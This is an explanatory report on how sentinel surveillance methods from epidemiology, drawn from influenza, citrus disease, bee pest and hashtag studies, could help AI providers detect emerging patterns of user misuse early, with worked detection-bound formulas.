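# Sentinel monitoring for new forms of AI misuse

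## What is sentinel monitoring, and what would it watch for in AI misuse?

Sentinel monitoring means watching a few well-chosen places closely to notice something new before it becomes common. The method comes from epidemiology, where it is usually called sentinel surveillance. It may also help AI companies and governments catch new forms of AI misuse (using AI for fraud, hacking, propaganda and other harm) while only a few people practise them.

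The 2009 influenza pandemic gives an example. On March 28, a nine-year-old girl in Imperial County, California, developed a cough and a high fever. Her clinic took part in an influenza surveillance project, so it sent a sample to a laboratory. Two days later, a ten-year-old boy in neighbouring San Diego County fell ill, and his clinic swabbed him for a trial of a new diagnostic device. Both children recovered, and ordinarily nobody would have investigated further. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found a swine influenza virus with a previously unreported combination of genes in both samples. According to CDC's *Swine Influenza A (H1N1) Infection in Two Children* (2009), neither child had had contact with pigs, investigators knew of no link between them, and flu activity in both counties was falling. Someone watching only overall flu activity would have concluded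 that the season was ending.

These were the first two US cases of the pandemic. Two separate projects of one Navy laboratory in San Diego detected them, according to *Department of Defense influenza and other respiratory disease surveillance* (Burke, Vest and colleagues, 2011). The border study that detected the girl's case was small, sampling 1,855 people from 2004 through 2009, or roughly one a day, according to *Influenza-like illness surveillance on the California-Mexico border, 2004-2009*.

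An AI company faces the same difficulty with larger numbers. Suppose a few dozen people in one country work out how to use a chatbot for a new kind of pension fraud. Their conversations are too few among millions to noticeably change any total, and the company's automatic filters, designed for older frauds, may miss them. An investigator reading conversations from that country, in that language, in that week might well notice the fraud. Nobody can read everything that closely, so the company has to choose where to look.

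### Sentinel surveillance and its alternatives

Health agencies sort surveillance by how much of the population it covers. Comprehensive surveillance covers cases from an area's whole population, while sentinel surveillance relies on a selected group of doctors, hospitals or laboratories, or on a selected part of the population. *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report* reprints these definitions from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control.

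The narrower system can collect more detail about each case. *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance* points out that a sentinel clinic can swab each flu patient to identify the type of virus, which no country could do for everyone. Each site takes more effort, but there are few of them. The World Health Organization (WHO), the source of much of the practical guidance, advised health ministries that a little good data is generally more useful than a lot of poor data (WHO, 2012). The main disadvantage, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Protocol for National Influenza Sentinel Surveillance* (2015), is that figures from the chosen sites may not describe the rest of the country if the sites do not resemble it.

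Universal reporting asks every doctor and hospital to report every case of the diseases on an official list. Mexico's national system collects weekly reports on 117 conditions from nearly all of the country's more than 19,000 hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices, according to *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* (Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues, 2013). A system like this counts known diseases well and reaches people whom no sentinel site serves, but it does badly with a disease that has no name yet. Mexico's list partly addressed this problem by including respiratory illness without a laboratory diagnosis. In the paper's almost day-by-day account of spring 2009, a sharp rise in those reports in early April helped officials see that the outbreak was widespread.

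Symptom-based monitoring, which epidemiologists call "syndromic surveillance", counts emergency room complaints, flu medicine sales or web searches instead of diagnoses. It is quick and picks up large changes. But in 2009 the early swine flu cases were far too few to stand out from ordinary flu, and no US system of this kind raised a statistical alert. Four of the earliest patients attracted attention only because their doctors belonged to a CDC reporting network and tested them.

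People scanning news and rumours noticed the illness first. HealthMap, a website that gathers disease reports from online sources, circulated Mexican press stories about a "mysterious" flu-like illness in the town of La Gloria on April 1, almost two weeks before CDC identified the virus. Veratect, a private firm in the same business, sent out an alert on April 6. But they could not tell this rumour from all the others. The *Washington Post* later quoted Veratect's medical director as having suspected a false alarm. WHO's *Crafting the Mosaic* (2023) warns that systems that collect reports of unusual events can also overwhelm a health agency that lacks the staff to sort and verify them.

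WHO treats sentinel sites mainly as a tool for routine monitoring, not early warning. Its 2012 standards state that the sites cannot detect new strains rapidly, and its Regional Office for Africa tells countries not to rely on them alone for early warning. The 2023 framework bases early detection on alert health workers, notifiable-disease reporting and laboratories, and classes sentinel clinics as routine monitoring. WHO has since replaced the 2012 standards, but its *Expanding the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System* (2025) still gives monitoring as the primary aim. By contrast, *The Sentiworld project*, a survey of sentinel networks in general practice, lists early detection of unusual patterns among the networks' objectives.

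Much of this disagreement is about what the sites are for. WHO wants clinics that resemble the whole country so that it can extrapolate from them. The California border clinics did not resemble the United States. They were on one of the busiest borders in the world, and the laboratory that served them tested samples far more thoroughly than an ordinary doctor would have. Location alone would not have been enough. Mexico had 520 sentinel influenza units, but the standard test there missed many infections, and nobody yet had a test for the new strain. The border clinics are the better model for monitoring AI misuse. A sentinel site in this sense is a place, group, language or product channel that someone watches more closely than the rest because new patterns should appear there early.

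An AI company can use versions of all four methods. An automatic classifier that scores every conversation is a form of universal reporting. Counting side effects, such as a jump in new accounts or in refused requests, resembles symptom-based monitoring. Investigators can scan forums, news and public incident databases for rumours. They can also read closely within a few chosen streams of traffic, which is the sentinel approach. Unlike a health ministry, which cannot swab everyone, a company can run a classifier that needs little compute over most of its traffic. But skilled attention is scarce, so choosing sentinel sites is mostly a decision about where to direct it.

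### The basic terms

The examples below follow one invented case, in which several accounts use a chatbot to write advertisements for flats that do not exist.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse pattern | A way of using an AI system for harm that several people or accounts repeat, as distinct from a single bad request | Thirty accounts ask for fake advertisements in much the same way |
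| Prevalence | The share of all conversations (or accounts) that show the pattern at a given time | 50 conversations in a million, or 0.005% |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that a detector flags | The detector flags 40 of the 50, or 80% |
| Specificity | The share of harmless cases that a detector rightly leaves alone | It leaves 99.9% of the rest alone and wrongly flags about 1,000 |
| Detection lag | The time between a case occurring and the earliest moment the detector could recognise it | Monday's advertisement looks ordinary until the user's requests on Thursday show that there is no flat: three days |
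| Reporting lag | The time between someone recognising a case and the report reaching a body that can act on it | A reviewer recognises the fraud on day 5, and the team that can ban accounts hears of it on day 12: seven days |

Even this fairly good detector would hand reviewers 25 harmless conversations for every fraudulent one, simply because the fraud is so rare.

The case of the boy in San Diego shows why the two lags need different remedies. He fell ill on March 30, and by April 1 the Navy laboratory had found an influenza A virus that matched no known human subtype. The sample then went by the usual route through laboratories in Wisconsin, and CDC learned of the case on April 13. Detection had taken two days, and reporting took another twelve. No one is easily blamed for the delay because, as Zhang and colleagues note, an odd flu sample at the end of the season is unremarkable. They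 estimate that with more urgency the worldwide alert could have come on about April 18 instead of April 25, but that the virus had already spread too far to contain by the earlier date.

### What an AI company can see

Threat intelligence is the work of finding out who is misusing a system, how they are doing it, and how it links to activity elsewhere. The *Threat Intelligence* page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists four sources for this work: the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners, and publicly available information.

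The most direct evidence is the conversation itself, including requests, answers and uploaded files. Account records show when a person signed up, how often they return and which language they write in. Payment details can link accounts that look separate. Network data such as internet addresses give a rough location, and may reveal that thirty apparent customers share two or three connections. None of this is conclusive, because people use other people's cards and common software can make a user in one country appear to be in another.

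The company cannot see a good deal of misuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on private hardware where no provider sees the conversations. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not retain their data, so investigators cannot search past conversations for a pattern they have only just learned to recognise. The provider also cannot see what happens to text after it leaves the system. It may know that a user asked for forty versions of a begging letter, but not whether anyone sent them or paid, which is information that banks, police and victims have.

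Health officials had the same trouble in 2009. On a joint call on April 16, US participants did not mention the new virus that the CDC had just identified, while their Mexican counterparts were struggling to explain outbreaks it had caused. According to Zhang and colleagues, each country had the information the other needed to understand its own cases.

### Three kinds of "new"

New misuse may be a new technique, an old technique used by new people, or an old technique used at a new scale. Because each would arise differently, we have reason to expect them to appear first in different places, but this needs to be tested against documented cases.

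Detectors have no earlier examples of a new technique to work from. The first sign is likely to be a conversation that fits no existing category, much like the virus that the Navy laboratory could not type. Skilled and curious users seem the most likely source, particularly just after a launch, when a new capability lets them do things they couldn't do before. Someone has to read the conversations, because the evidence is in their content.

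When new groups of people start using an old technique, their conversations look familiar. For example, a fraud script long known in English might appear in Swahili, or teenagers might start doing what only organised criminals did before. The totals may hardly change, but the change in who is using the technique should appear in data on accounts, language and location, and in places the technique had not yet reached. Mexican officials had a similar clue when they saw severe cases of pneumonia, a familiar disease, in healthy adults between 20 and 40, which was new to them.

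When an old technique grows to a new scale, individual conversations and users may not look unusual. Counting cases across all traffic will detect this growth better than close reading at a few sites, although the sites can supply a baseline. The count needs to be divided by total use, because if fraud attempts and total use both double, prevalence has not changed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by classifying a harm as in "rapid expansion" only when incident rates grow faster than deployment of the system. If the growth comes from a single operator running hundreds of accounts, however, payment and network data might expose it before any total does.

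### Where the comparison with disease holds, and where it may fail

Misuse spreads from person to person, much like an infection. Someone shares a method that works, others try it, and some of them share it again. While users are still few, growth is roughly proportional to the number who already have the method. Delays therefore matter a lot. If cases double every week, a four-week delay means sixteen times as many.

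Under-reporting also affects both. Abraham and colleagues argue that a raw count of AI incidents mixes how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, how much use there is, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. A rise in reports could come from any of these. Some under-reporting is deliberate. Burke and colleagues recount that in 2009 many officials abroad feared that reporting flu cases would hurt their economies. A company that discovers misuse of its own product has a similar reason to keep quiet.

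The comparison is weaker here because sentinel surveillance depends on sick people going to a doctor for help, whereas people who misuse AI try to hide it. They can also deliberately avoid monitoring, which a virus cannot do. A fraudster who learns that a company watches one language closely can write in another, so a monitoring plan has to allow for attackers who adapt. Also, not all misuse spreads by copying. When a more capable model comes out, many people may have the same idea in the same week, leaving no slow early phase to catch.

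Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes using language models to score the output of other language models, and concedes that the instrument and the thing it measures then belong to the same class of system. This raises a separate difficulty, which laboratory tests for influenza don't have. If a company monitors its chatbot with a similar model, both may misread the same request.

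Finally, a banned user can open an account with another provider or switch to an open-weight model, and the pattern then disappears from the first company's figures. A fall in cases is therefore less reassuring at an AI company than at a well-run sentinel clinic, because the misuse may simply have moved somewhere the company cannot see.

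## How do epidemiologists choose where to watch?

Many sentinel networks grew out of convenience. Iowa's influenza network in 2007 consisted of 19 clinics and laboratories that had volunteered. The bee inspectors of England and Wales spread their sentinel apiaries fairly evenly so that each region had a similar workload. Researchers have since developed more deliberate rules for choosing sites and compared them with networks like these, mostly in computer simulations because a real outbreak can't be repeated with different sites. Some rules assume that something new may turn up wherever there are people, while others assume that it enters at particular places or passes along particular contacts.

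### Covering the most people

The simplest rule is to put sites where they reach the most people. *How many suffice?* (Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues, 2013) tested this rule in Iowa, a state of about three million people, using 117 candidate sites. It assumed that each site serves everyone within a 30-minute drive.

Checking every possible set of 19 would take far too long, so their algorithm builds the network one site at a time. It first picks the candidate site with the most people within 30 minutes. It then repeatedly adds the site that reaches the most people not already covered, until it has enough sites. Suppose a northern clinic reaches 100,000 people, a central one 90,000 and a southern one 50,000, but 70,000 of the central clinic's people also live near the northern one. The algorithm picks the northern clinic and then the southern one, because the central clinic would add only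 20,000 people. This method, called a greedy algorithm, can miss the best set, but it always covers at least 63% as many people as the best set would. It needs only population figures, so countries with poor health records can use it.

Fairchild and colleagues tested the chosen sites on eight years of past illness, using two million billing records from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For each case, they estimated the patient's chance of going to one of the sites. That chance fell with driving distance and rose with the number of patients the site usually saw. The algorithm's 19 sites caught 28.5% of cases, compared with 24.2% for the 19 volunteer sites, and 17 of the algorithm's sites were enough to match the volunteers. Random networks of 19 sites caught 13.7% on average, although the best caught 28.9%.

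The algorithm did slightly better than the volunteers. A rival algorithm, which minimises the total distance between people and their nearest site, caught only 22.2%, less than the volunteers did. Yet on a smaller set of about 30,000 records that named influenza, the rival needed just 12 sites to match the volunteers. The ranking of methods evidently depends on which records count as cases.

Far fewer sites could follow the timing of the season. Two well-placed sites tracked the rise and fall of cases with a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect, and a single site reached 0.67. Fairchild and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many sites it takes to match the volunteers on timing. They report 11 in one place, six in another, and elsewhere a reduction of 59%, which would leave about eight. The timing result is less useful for early warning than it looks, because influenza reaches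 the whole of Iowa every winter and almost any busy clinic will see cases rise and fall. Something new and rare might not reach those two clinics until it had become common.

The coverage rule also favours cities and can leave thinly populated areas with nothing. Oliveira, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Human Mobility and Health Care Coverage in Sentinel Surveillance*, calculated how correcting this in Brazil would affect overall coverage. The country's influenza network had sites in 199 cities, but nine of its 34 Indigenous health districts, home to 1.11 million people, had none. The researchers used a program to choose 199 cities that would capture as many of a disease's probable travel routes as possible while including at least one city in every district. The new list captured 69.2% of the routes, compared with 52.4% for the existing network. An earlier version without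 the district requirement had captured 70%.

Guaranteeing every district a site therefore meant giving up less than one percentage point. However, the researchers only made a calculation on a map and did not simulate outbreaks. One site also covers only a single city, while the districts average about the size of Austria.

### Watching where new things enter

A pest that comes from abroad will probably arrive near a port, an importer or a market, so it makes sense to watch there. *Efficient use of sentinel sites* (Keeling, Datta and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to the 131 sentinel apiaries that the National Bee Unit supports in England and Wales. Inspectors visit these regularly to look for foreign pests such as the small hive beetle. The two countries have more than 50,000 apiaries, and an ordinary beekeeper may take a long time to notice an unfamiliar mite.

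The researchers simulated outbreaks that began in ten apiaries close to likely points of entry, including bee importers, fruit and vegetable markets, freight depots and airports. They then searched for the 131 positions that would keep the average outbreak smallest when it was detected. Those positions did as well as about 500 random ones, while the existing network did no better than 131 random ones.

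This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Keeling and colleagues started most of their outbreaks near import sites. They then found that sentinels near those sites detected the outbreaks sooner, which they acknowledge is to be expected. A planner can hope for the roughly fourfold gain if the map of entry points is right, but much of it would disappear if the pests actually arrived some other way.

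Their other findings depend less on geography. Sentinels help most when everyone else is slow to notice a problem. They also help more when an outbreak grows fast, which surprised the researchers. If an outbreak doubles every week, making one apiary in a thousand a sentinel substantially reduces the outbreak's size at detection. For a fixed number of inspections, visiting each site three to five times a season generally worked better than visiting a few sites constantly or a great many once. In the best arrangements, each sentinel's neighbourhood also had roughly the same expected amount of infection, so sites were closer together where risk was high and farther apart where it was low. But Keeling and colleagues add that teaching ordinary beekeepers what to look for might be a better use of the money than sentinels.

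### When the riskiest places should not get every site

Mastin, Gottwald and colleagues (2020) found in *Optimising risk-based surveillance for early detection of invasive plant pathogens* that, even with a good risk map, it is usually a mistake to put every site at the most dangerous points. They studied huanglongbing, a bacterial disease of citrus trees that devastated Florida's growers after its discovery there in 2005. Their model simulated 1,000 epidemics across the state and stopped each one when prevalence reached 1%. They then searched for the set of 20 sites most likely to reveal the disease before that point. They assumed that inspectors examined 50 trees at each site once a year and recognised half of the detectably infected ones.

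The best 20 sites fell into eight separate areas and had a 97% chance of catching the disease in time. Conventional ways of choosing sites needed 2 to 13 times as many sites for the same chance of detection.

A small example from the paper explains why. Imagine three patches of trees. Two are neighbours, so they always catch the disease together, and the last is far away. In two of three equally likely epidemics the neighbours have the disease, and in the remaining one only the distant patch has it. An inspector has time for two visits. If *s* is the chance that a visit to an infected patch reveals the disease, then:

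- visiting both neighbours succeeds with probability ⅔ × [1 − (1 − *s*)²];
- visiting one neighbour and the distant patch succeeds with probability ⅔*s* + ⅓*s*, which is simply *s*.

| Chance that a visit reveals the disease | Both neighbours | One neighbour and the distant patch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% | 90% |

Visiting the other neighbour is valuable when the test is poor, because it gives the inspector a second chance to detect the disease. A good test makes that visit mostly redundant, so the time is better spent on the distant patch, even though that patch is less likely to have the disease. The full Florida model also favoured spreading the sites out when tests were sensitive and concentrating them in a few hot spots when tests were weak.

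Planners without such a model can get a fairly good approximation by multiplying the chance that the disease enters an area by the amount of citrus there. Of the simple measures that Mastin and colleagues tried, this came closest to the best arrangement. Entry risk alone did worse, because the disease may enter an area with few trees to infect.

Some real-world evidence supports the model. Before 2005, Florida's inspectors concentrated on three areas, none of which the model recommends, and the first detection was near a site that it does recommend. But this evidence comes from a single epidemic, and the researchers fitted the model partly to data from it.

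Concentrating samples is sometimes better than spreading them out. *A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2017) examines citrus diseases that pass back and forth between trees and insects. It concludes that if cost rises in proportion to the number of samples, inspectors should generally test only trees or only insects, whichever has the higher prevalence relative to the cost of a test. For example, if infection is three times as common in insects as in trees and testing an insect costs twice as much, inspectors should test only insects.

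The two findings are compatible. Trees and insects infect each other, so the disease grows in both at once, and a sample of either is evidence about both. But in the three-patch example, the distant patch can have the disease while the neighbours are healthy, so sampling the neighbours will not reveal it. A planner therefore needs to know whether two places tend to have the same outbreaks before splitting a budget between them.

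### Watching well-connected people

Diseases also travel along contacts between people, and some people have many more contacts than others. *Efficient sentinel surveillance strategies for preventing epidemics on networks* (Colman, Holme and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of placing five sentinels in simulated networks of 200 people. One was to pick the five people with the most contacts, known as hubs. The other was to divide the network into five regions and pick the best-connected person in each.

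Watching hubs worked better when a few people had far more contacts than the rest. Watching separate regions worked better when the network was modular, meaning that it consisted of tight groups with few links between them. In a modular network, several hubs may sit in one group and all miss an outbreak in another, which is the same problem as visiting both of the neighbouring citrus patches.

The researchers also tried 16 real networks, including networks of school pupils, railway stations and people at risk of infection through sex or drug use. Modularity was the better guide in these networks. The hubs were the best choice in four of them no matter how much of the network the researchers knew, and those four were the least divided: a hospital, a group of Kenyan households, a conference and UK domestic flights.

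Few health agencies have a complete map of who meets whom. Colman and colleagues found that knowing a random 10% of the links was almost as useful as knowing all of them. With an incomplete map, picking the best-connected people on it was usually the best strategy, except in strongly divided networks where very few links were known. These results are averages, and individual runs varied widely. The largest real network had about 2,500 members, and the researchers leave open whether the results hold for bigger ones.

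Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, do without a map. They pick people at random, ask each to name friends, and watch the friends. This works because people with more friends are more likely to be named. If the number of friends per person has mean μ and variance σ², the named friends have μ + σ²/μ friends on average. Suppose half of a population has two friends each and the other half has ten. The mean is 6 and the variance is 16, so a randomly named friend has 6 + 16/6, or about 8.7, friends on average.

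During the swine flu wave of autumn 2009, researchers followed 319 randomly chosen Harvard undergraduates and 425 friends whom those students had named. Based on diagnoses at the university health service, the epidemic among the friends ran 13.9 days ahead of the epidemic in the random group. The difference was statistically significant by day 16, which was 46 days before daily diagnoses peaked. Asking students how popular they thought they were did not give a comparable lead.

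However, the lead shrank to 3.2 days when Christakis and Fowler used the students' self-reported symptoms instead of diagnoses. Medical staff diagnosed influenza in 8% of the students, while 32% reported symptoms. The two-week figure therefore describes only those who went to a doctor, and it comes from one outbreak on one campus. Planners should expect some lead from this method but not count on two weeks.

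Influenza is also a poor stand-in for anything people choose to copy. In *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks* (2014), Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues therefore tested the method on Twitter hashtags, keywords that mark a post's topic. Their data covered 40 million users over six months of 2009. They drew five random samples of 50,000 users and, for each, an equal number of accounts that its members followed. The followed accounts used 30 of the 32 most widespread hashtags earlier than the random samples did, with a mean lead of 7.1 days across all 32.

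The followed accounts also posted more, at 154 posts each over the six months compared with 55, and people who post more tend to be early with everything. To test whether this explained the lead, the researchers took 24 popular hashtags that had first appeared during the study and shuffled the times at which people had used them. This kept the difference in activity but removed any real spread from user to user. For about 65% of the hashtags, the actual lead was larger than the shuffled data could explain, so activity accounts for part of the lead but probably not all of it. The leads ranged from 20 days to a few hours or nothing.

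The random group also helps show why a hashtag is spreading. If a television programme mentions the hashtag, both groups should start using it at about the same time, whereas if users copy it from each other, the followed accounts should use it first. The same comparison could help explain a sudden rise in misuse, which might mean that people are sharing a method or that many of them had the same idea after a product launch.

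Choosing a sample size is harder. Very small samples contain too few users of any one hashtag, and in very large samples the two groups overlap so much that the difference between them disappears. Most hashtags never had more than a few hundred users, which is too few to study with a random sample of Twitter users, and a new form of misuse would start out equally rare.

### Using travellers to see into places with weak surveillance

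Sometimes the place that most needs watching has few laboratories or publishes little. Travellers returning from it can then serve as sentinels. Between September 2025 and January 2026, specialist travel clinics in the GeoSentinel network reported 111 people who had caught chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain, in Cuba. Díaz-Menéndez, Castilletti and colleagues (2026) report in *Epidemiological and genomic features of chikungunya virus disease in travellers* that the cases came from 13 countries, and that the network had previously recorded only ten since the virus first reached Cuba. The clinics could not calculate an infection rate because they did not know how many people had visited the island. But such a large increase, seen in many countries at once, was hard to explain as an accident of reporting.

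Cuban doctors had found the outbreak first. *Chikungunya Outbreak, Cuba, July 2025* (Perez, Resik and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small town in Matanzas Province reported a rise in fevers on July 16. Local tests for dengue came back negative. On July 21 the national reference laboratory received 12 samples, and it found chikungunya in eight of them. That was about six weeks before the earliest possible date for the travellers' signal. The travellers' signal was still valuable because it gave other countries evidence that did not depend on Cuban reporting.

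This method is slow because someone has to fall ill, travel and seek help. The median time between first symptoms and a visit to a GeoSentinel clinic was 16 days. *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics through a global network*, a 2024 modelling study of COVID-19, concludes that surveillance at the source works better than surveillance of travellers. When doctors in Wuhan reported the new disease, tests on aircraft waste would very probably have missed it. Travellers are more useful for tracking a disease after it has been detected. *Travel surveillance uncovers dengue virus dynamics and introductions in the Caribbean* (2023) found that dengue cases among people returning to Florida rose and fell with local transmission in the Caribbean, where official counts can be far from the true numbers.

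St-Onge, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks*, simulated a respiratory virus spreading through the world's air traffic while selected airports tested the waste from arriving planes. A network of 20 airports was only about 20% slower to detect the virus than one that included every international airport. Doubling the network to 40 airports improved detection time by less than 10%. Choosing airports by passenger numbers, by the variety of places their passengers came from, or with a greedy algorithm gave similar results. Elaborate optimisation helped far less here than in Florida's orchards, perhaps because a busy airport already receives people from almost everywhere.

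Detection times varied widely around this average. The simulated network took about 14 days to detect an outbreak that began in Geneva and about 66 days for one in Kalemie, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from which few people fly abroad. When the researchers optimised the network for outbreaks starting in Africa, many of the chosen airports were in Africa, but others were in Europe, and Paris Charles de Gaulle ranked second. The best place to detect a region's outbreaks may therefore be outside it, in a place its people often visit.

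### What the rules would mean for an AI provider

The studies above deal with diseases, pests and hashtags, so the AI counterparts below are analogies and not tested methods.

| Rule | AI counterpart | Data a provider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the most people | Watch the languages, countries and products that together include the most users, counting each user once | Active accounts by language, country and product, and how far these groups overlap |
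| Guarantee each small group a site | Reserve some close reading for every language or region, however small | Usage figures for small groups, and reviewers who know the languages |
| Watch the points of entry | Watch new features, early-access programmes and newly opened markets | Launch dates, lists of who has access, and records of where earlier misuse patterns first appeared |
| Spread sites across separate areas of risk | Drop a site that only repeats what another one shows, unless the detector is weak | Dated past cases from each site, and the detector's sensitivity there |
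| Watch hubs, or friends of random people | Watch accounts whose methods others copy, or accounts linked to randomly chosen ones | Links between accounts, such as shared workspaces, referrals, payment details or nearly identical requests |
| Follow travellers | Watch for methods that users bring from places the provider sees badly, such as open-weight models or other companies' products | Changes in an account's language, location or product over time, and reports from other providers |

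The coverage rule is the easiest to apply, since any provider can count its users. The network rule is the hardest, because chatbot users mostly talk to the chatbot and not to each other. Twitter publishes who follows whom, but a chatbot provider would have to guess at users' connections from indirect evidence, such as a shared payment card. People who share a card may be partners in a fraud or members of the same family.

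A subtler problem with rules based on risk is that a provider's map of risk would come largely from misuse it had already caught, mostly in places where it was already looking. A honeybee inspector, by contrast, can get a list of importers without having found a single pest. A modest random sample from the places the provider wasn't watching would help show whether its map is wrong.

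## How do sample size, detector errors and delay decide how early a pattern is found?

After deciding where to watch, a company still has to decide how many conversations to sample there, how good a detector to use, and how long it can wait for an answer. Plant epidemiologists have a formula that combines all three to estimate how common something will have become by the time anyone finds it.

In the simplest case, the average prevalence of an infection at first discovery is its daily growth rate divided by the number of samples per day, as Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015) showed in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*. If an infection grows by 1% a day and inspectors check 100 trees a day, they should on average first find it when about one tree in 10,000 has it. The rule worked well in simulated epidemics and on data from real ones, but it assumes that inspectors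 recognise every infected tree they check, from the day of infection. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, extended it to detectors that miss some cases and recognise others late.

### The formula, step by step

Suppose a company samples N conversations every Δ days, or N/Δ a day. A share q of today's conversations show the pattern, and this share grows at rate r per day. The detector has sensitivity Se and a detection lag of λ days. The reasoning below follows the 2017 paper on citrus diseases by Mastin and colleagues, with small changes to include lag and sensitivity.

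1. Count today's finds. Because of the lag, the detector can only now recognise conversations from λ days ago, when the pattern was rarer by a factor of e^(rλ). On average it therefore finds Se × N/Δ × q ÷ e^(rλ) cases today.
2. Add the finds from all earlier days. When something grows exponentially, its running total is today's figure divided by r. A pattern that doubles every week has an r of 0.099, so the total is about ten times today's finds.
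3. Work out the chance that the company has still found nothing. If finds are rare and independent, and m is the number it should have made on average, this chance is e^(−m). With three expected finds, it is 5%.
4. Set this chance equal to 1 − x and solve for q.

The result is:

q = −ln(1 − x) · r · e^(rλ) / (Se · N/Δ)

The company has probability x of finding the pattern before its prevalence passes q. For x = 95%, −ln(1 − x) is almost exactly 3, so by the time the detector would have made three finds on average, there is a 95% chance that it has made at least one.

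The formula assumes that the sample is random, that monitoring was already running when the pattern began, and that the pattern grows at a steady exponential rate while it is rare. It also assumes that samples are taken often enough that little growth happens between them, that the detector has the same chance of recognising every case once the lag has passed, and that it never raises a false alarm. The last assumption is reasonable for plant inspectors, who send every suspicious sample to a laboratory, but much less so for an AI company.

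Suppose a pattern doubles every seven days, the company samples 100,000 conversations a day, and its detector has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a lag of three days. The 95% bound is then 3 × 0.099 × 1.35 ÷ 50,000, or about 8 conversations per million. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that would be 80 a day. If the lag is 14 days, the pattern doubles twice before the detector can recognise it, and the bound rises to about 24 per million.

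These are cautious figures. With the three-day lag, the company has an even chance of finding the pattern before it reaches 1.8 per million.

### What each improvement is worth in days

Because the pattern doubles in prevalence every week, halving the prevalence at which it can be detected means finding it a week earlier. Quite different improvements can therefore be compared by how much sooner they allow the pattern to be found.

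| Change to the example with the three-day lag | 95% bound, per million | Date of reaching the bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | |
| No lag | 6 | 3 days earlier |
| Lag of 14 days | 24 | 11 days later |
| Sensitivity of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 16 | 7 days later |
| Half the sample | 16 | 7 days later |
| Ten times the sample | 0.8 | 23 days earlier |

Halving a detector's sensitivity delays detection by one doubling time, and each day of reporting lag delays it by a day. A company that turned a mediocre detector into a perfect one would detect a pattern a week earlier, but it could gain the same week by cutting a ten-day lag to three days. Cutting the lag may only require someone to check the queue more often.

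Lag matters most for fast-growing patterns. If the pattern doubles every three and a half days, it doubles four times during a 14-day lag, and the bound rises from 24 to 190 per million.

The formula also shows why the choice of site can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose a pattern exists only in one language, which makes up 1% of a company's traffic. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 1,000 in that language. A company that guessed the language correctly could do as well by sampling 1,000 conversations in that language alone. This is the main argument for giving small languages their own quotas.

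*Epidemiologically-based strategies for the detection of emerging plant pathogens* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2022) compares testing trees with testing insects to detect a bacterium that kills olive trees in southern Italy. Insects called spittlebugs carry the bacterium between trees. In the paper's model, infection was about four times as common in the insects as in the trees early in an outbreak. To be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of trees had the disease, inspectors would have to examine 10,384 trees or 3,106 insects. Laboratory tests on single insects made the smaller sample more expensive, at about €88,000 compared with €57,000 for the trees, but testing the insects in batches of five cut the cost to €19,000. The advantage of testing insects depends on sparse data, and it disappeared when the model used a lower estimate of infection in the insects.

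The figure of 10,384 trees is so high mainly because an infected olive tree shows no symptoms for about 313 days. By the time inspectors could see symptoms in 10% of trees, around 80% would have the disease. If symptoms appeared at once, about 230 trees would be enough.

This calculation also helps a company interpret a lack of findings. If it has run the monitoring in the first example for some time and found nothing, a pattern with that growth rate, which its detector could recognise half the time, is probably below 8 per million, though it may still be present.

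*Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* (Wohl, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a paper on COVID-19, uses a separate method to calculate how many virus samples a laboratory must sequence to find a new variant before it causes 1% of infections. For a variant growing at 0.1 a day, a 95% chance of finding it in time requires 196 sequences a week, close to the 210 given by the formula above. The results differ partly because the paper uses a growth curve that gradually levels off and a definite starting point. Like Mastin and colleagues, Wohl, Lee and colleagues assume random sampling, and they leave out the time between collecting a sample and getting the result, which the formula would count as lag.

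### A cheap slow detector or a costly fast one?

Mastin and colleagues developed the 2019 formula mainly to find out whether faster tests are worth their price. Faster tests find cases sooner but cost more, so an inspector with a fixed budget can use fewer of them.

Their rule starts by dividing each detector's cost per sample by its sensitivity. This gives the cost of one find if every sample were a true case. The fast detector is the better choice only if its cost per find, relative to the slow one's, is smaller than the factor by which the pattern grows during the slow detector's extra lag:

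(cost₁ / Se₁) / (cost₂ / Se₂) < e^(r(λ₂ − λ₁))

Mastin and colleagues applied the rule to *Phytophthora ramorum*, a fungus-like organism that attacks rhododendrons and larches in the UK. Inspectors can look for damaged leaves, which costs £10 a shrub, has a sensitivity of 0.65 and detects infection after about 14 days. Or they can use a portable test (detector 1 in the rule), which costs £16 a shrub, has a sensitivity of 0.53 and detects infection after about three days. The cost per find is £15 for looking and £30 for testing, a ratio of 1.96. But the disease takes about 210 days to double, so it grows by only 4% in the 11 extra days. Visual inspection therefore beat the early test by a factor of 1.9.

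To reverse this result, the disease would have to double about every 12 days, or the test would have to detect infection 206 days before inspectors could see it. Even a test that never missed an infection would only just match the inspectors. The comparison slightly favors the inspectors, because their sensitivity comes from the best ten of the 16 who took a proficiency test.

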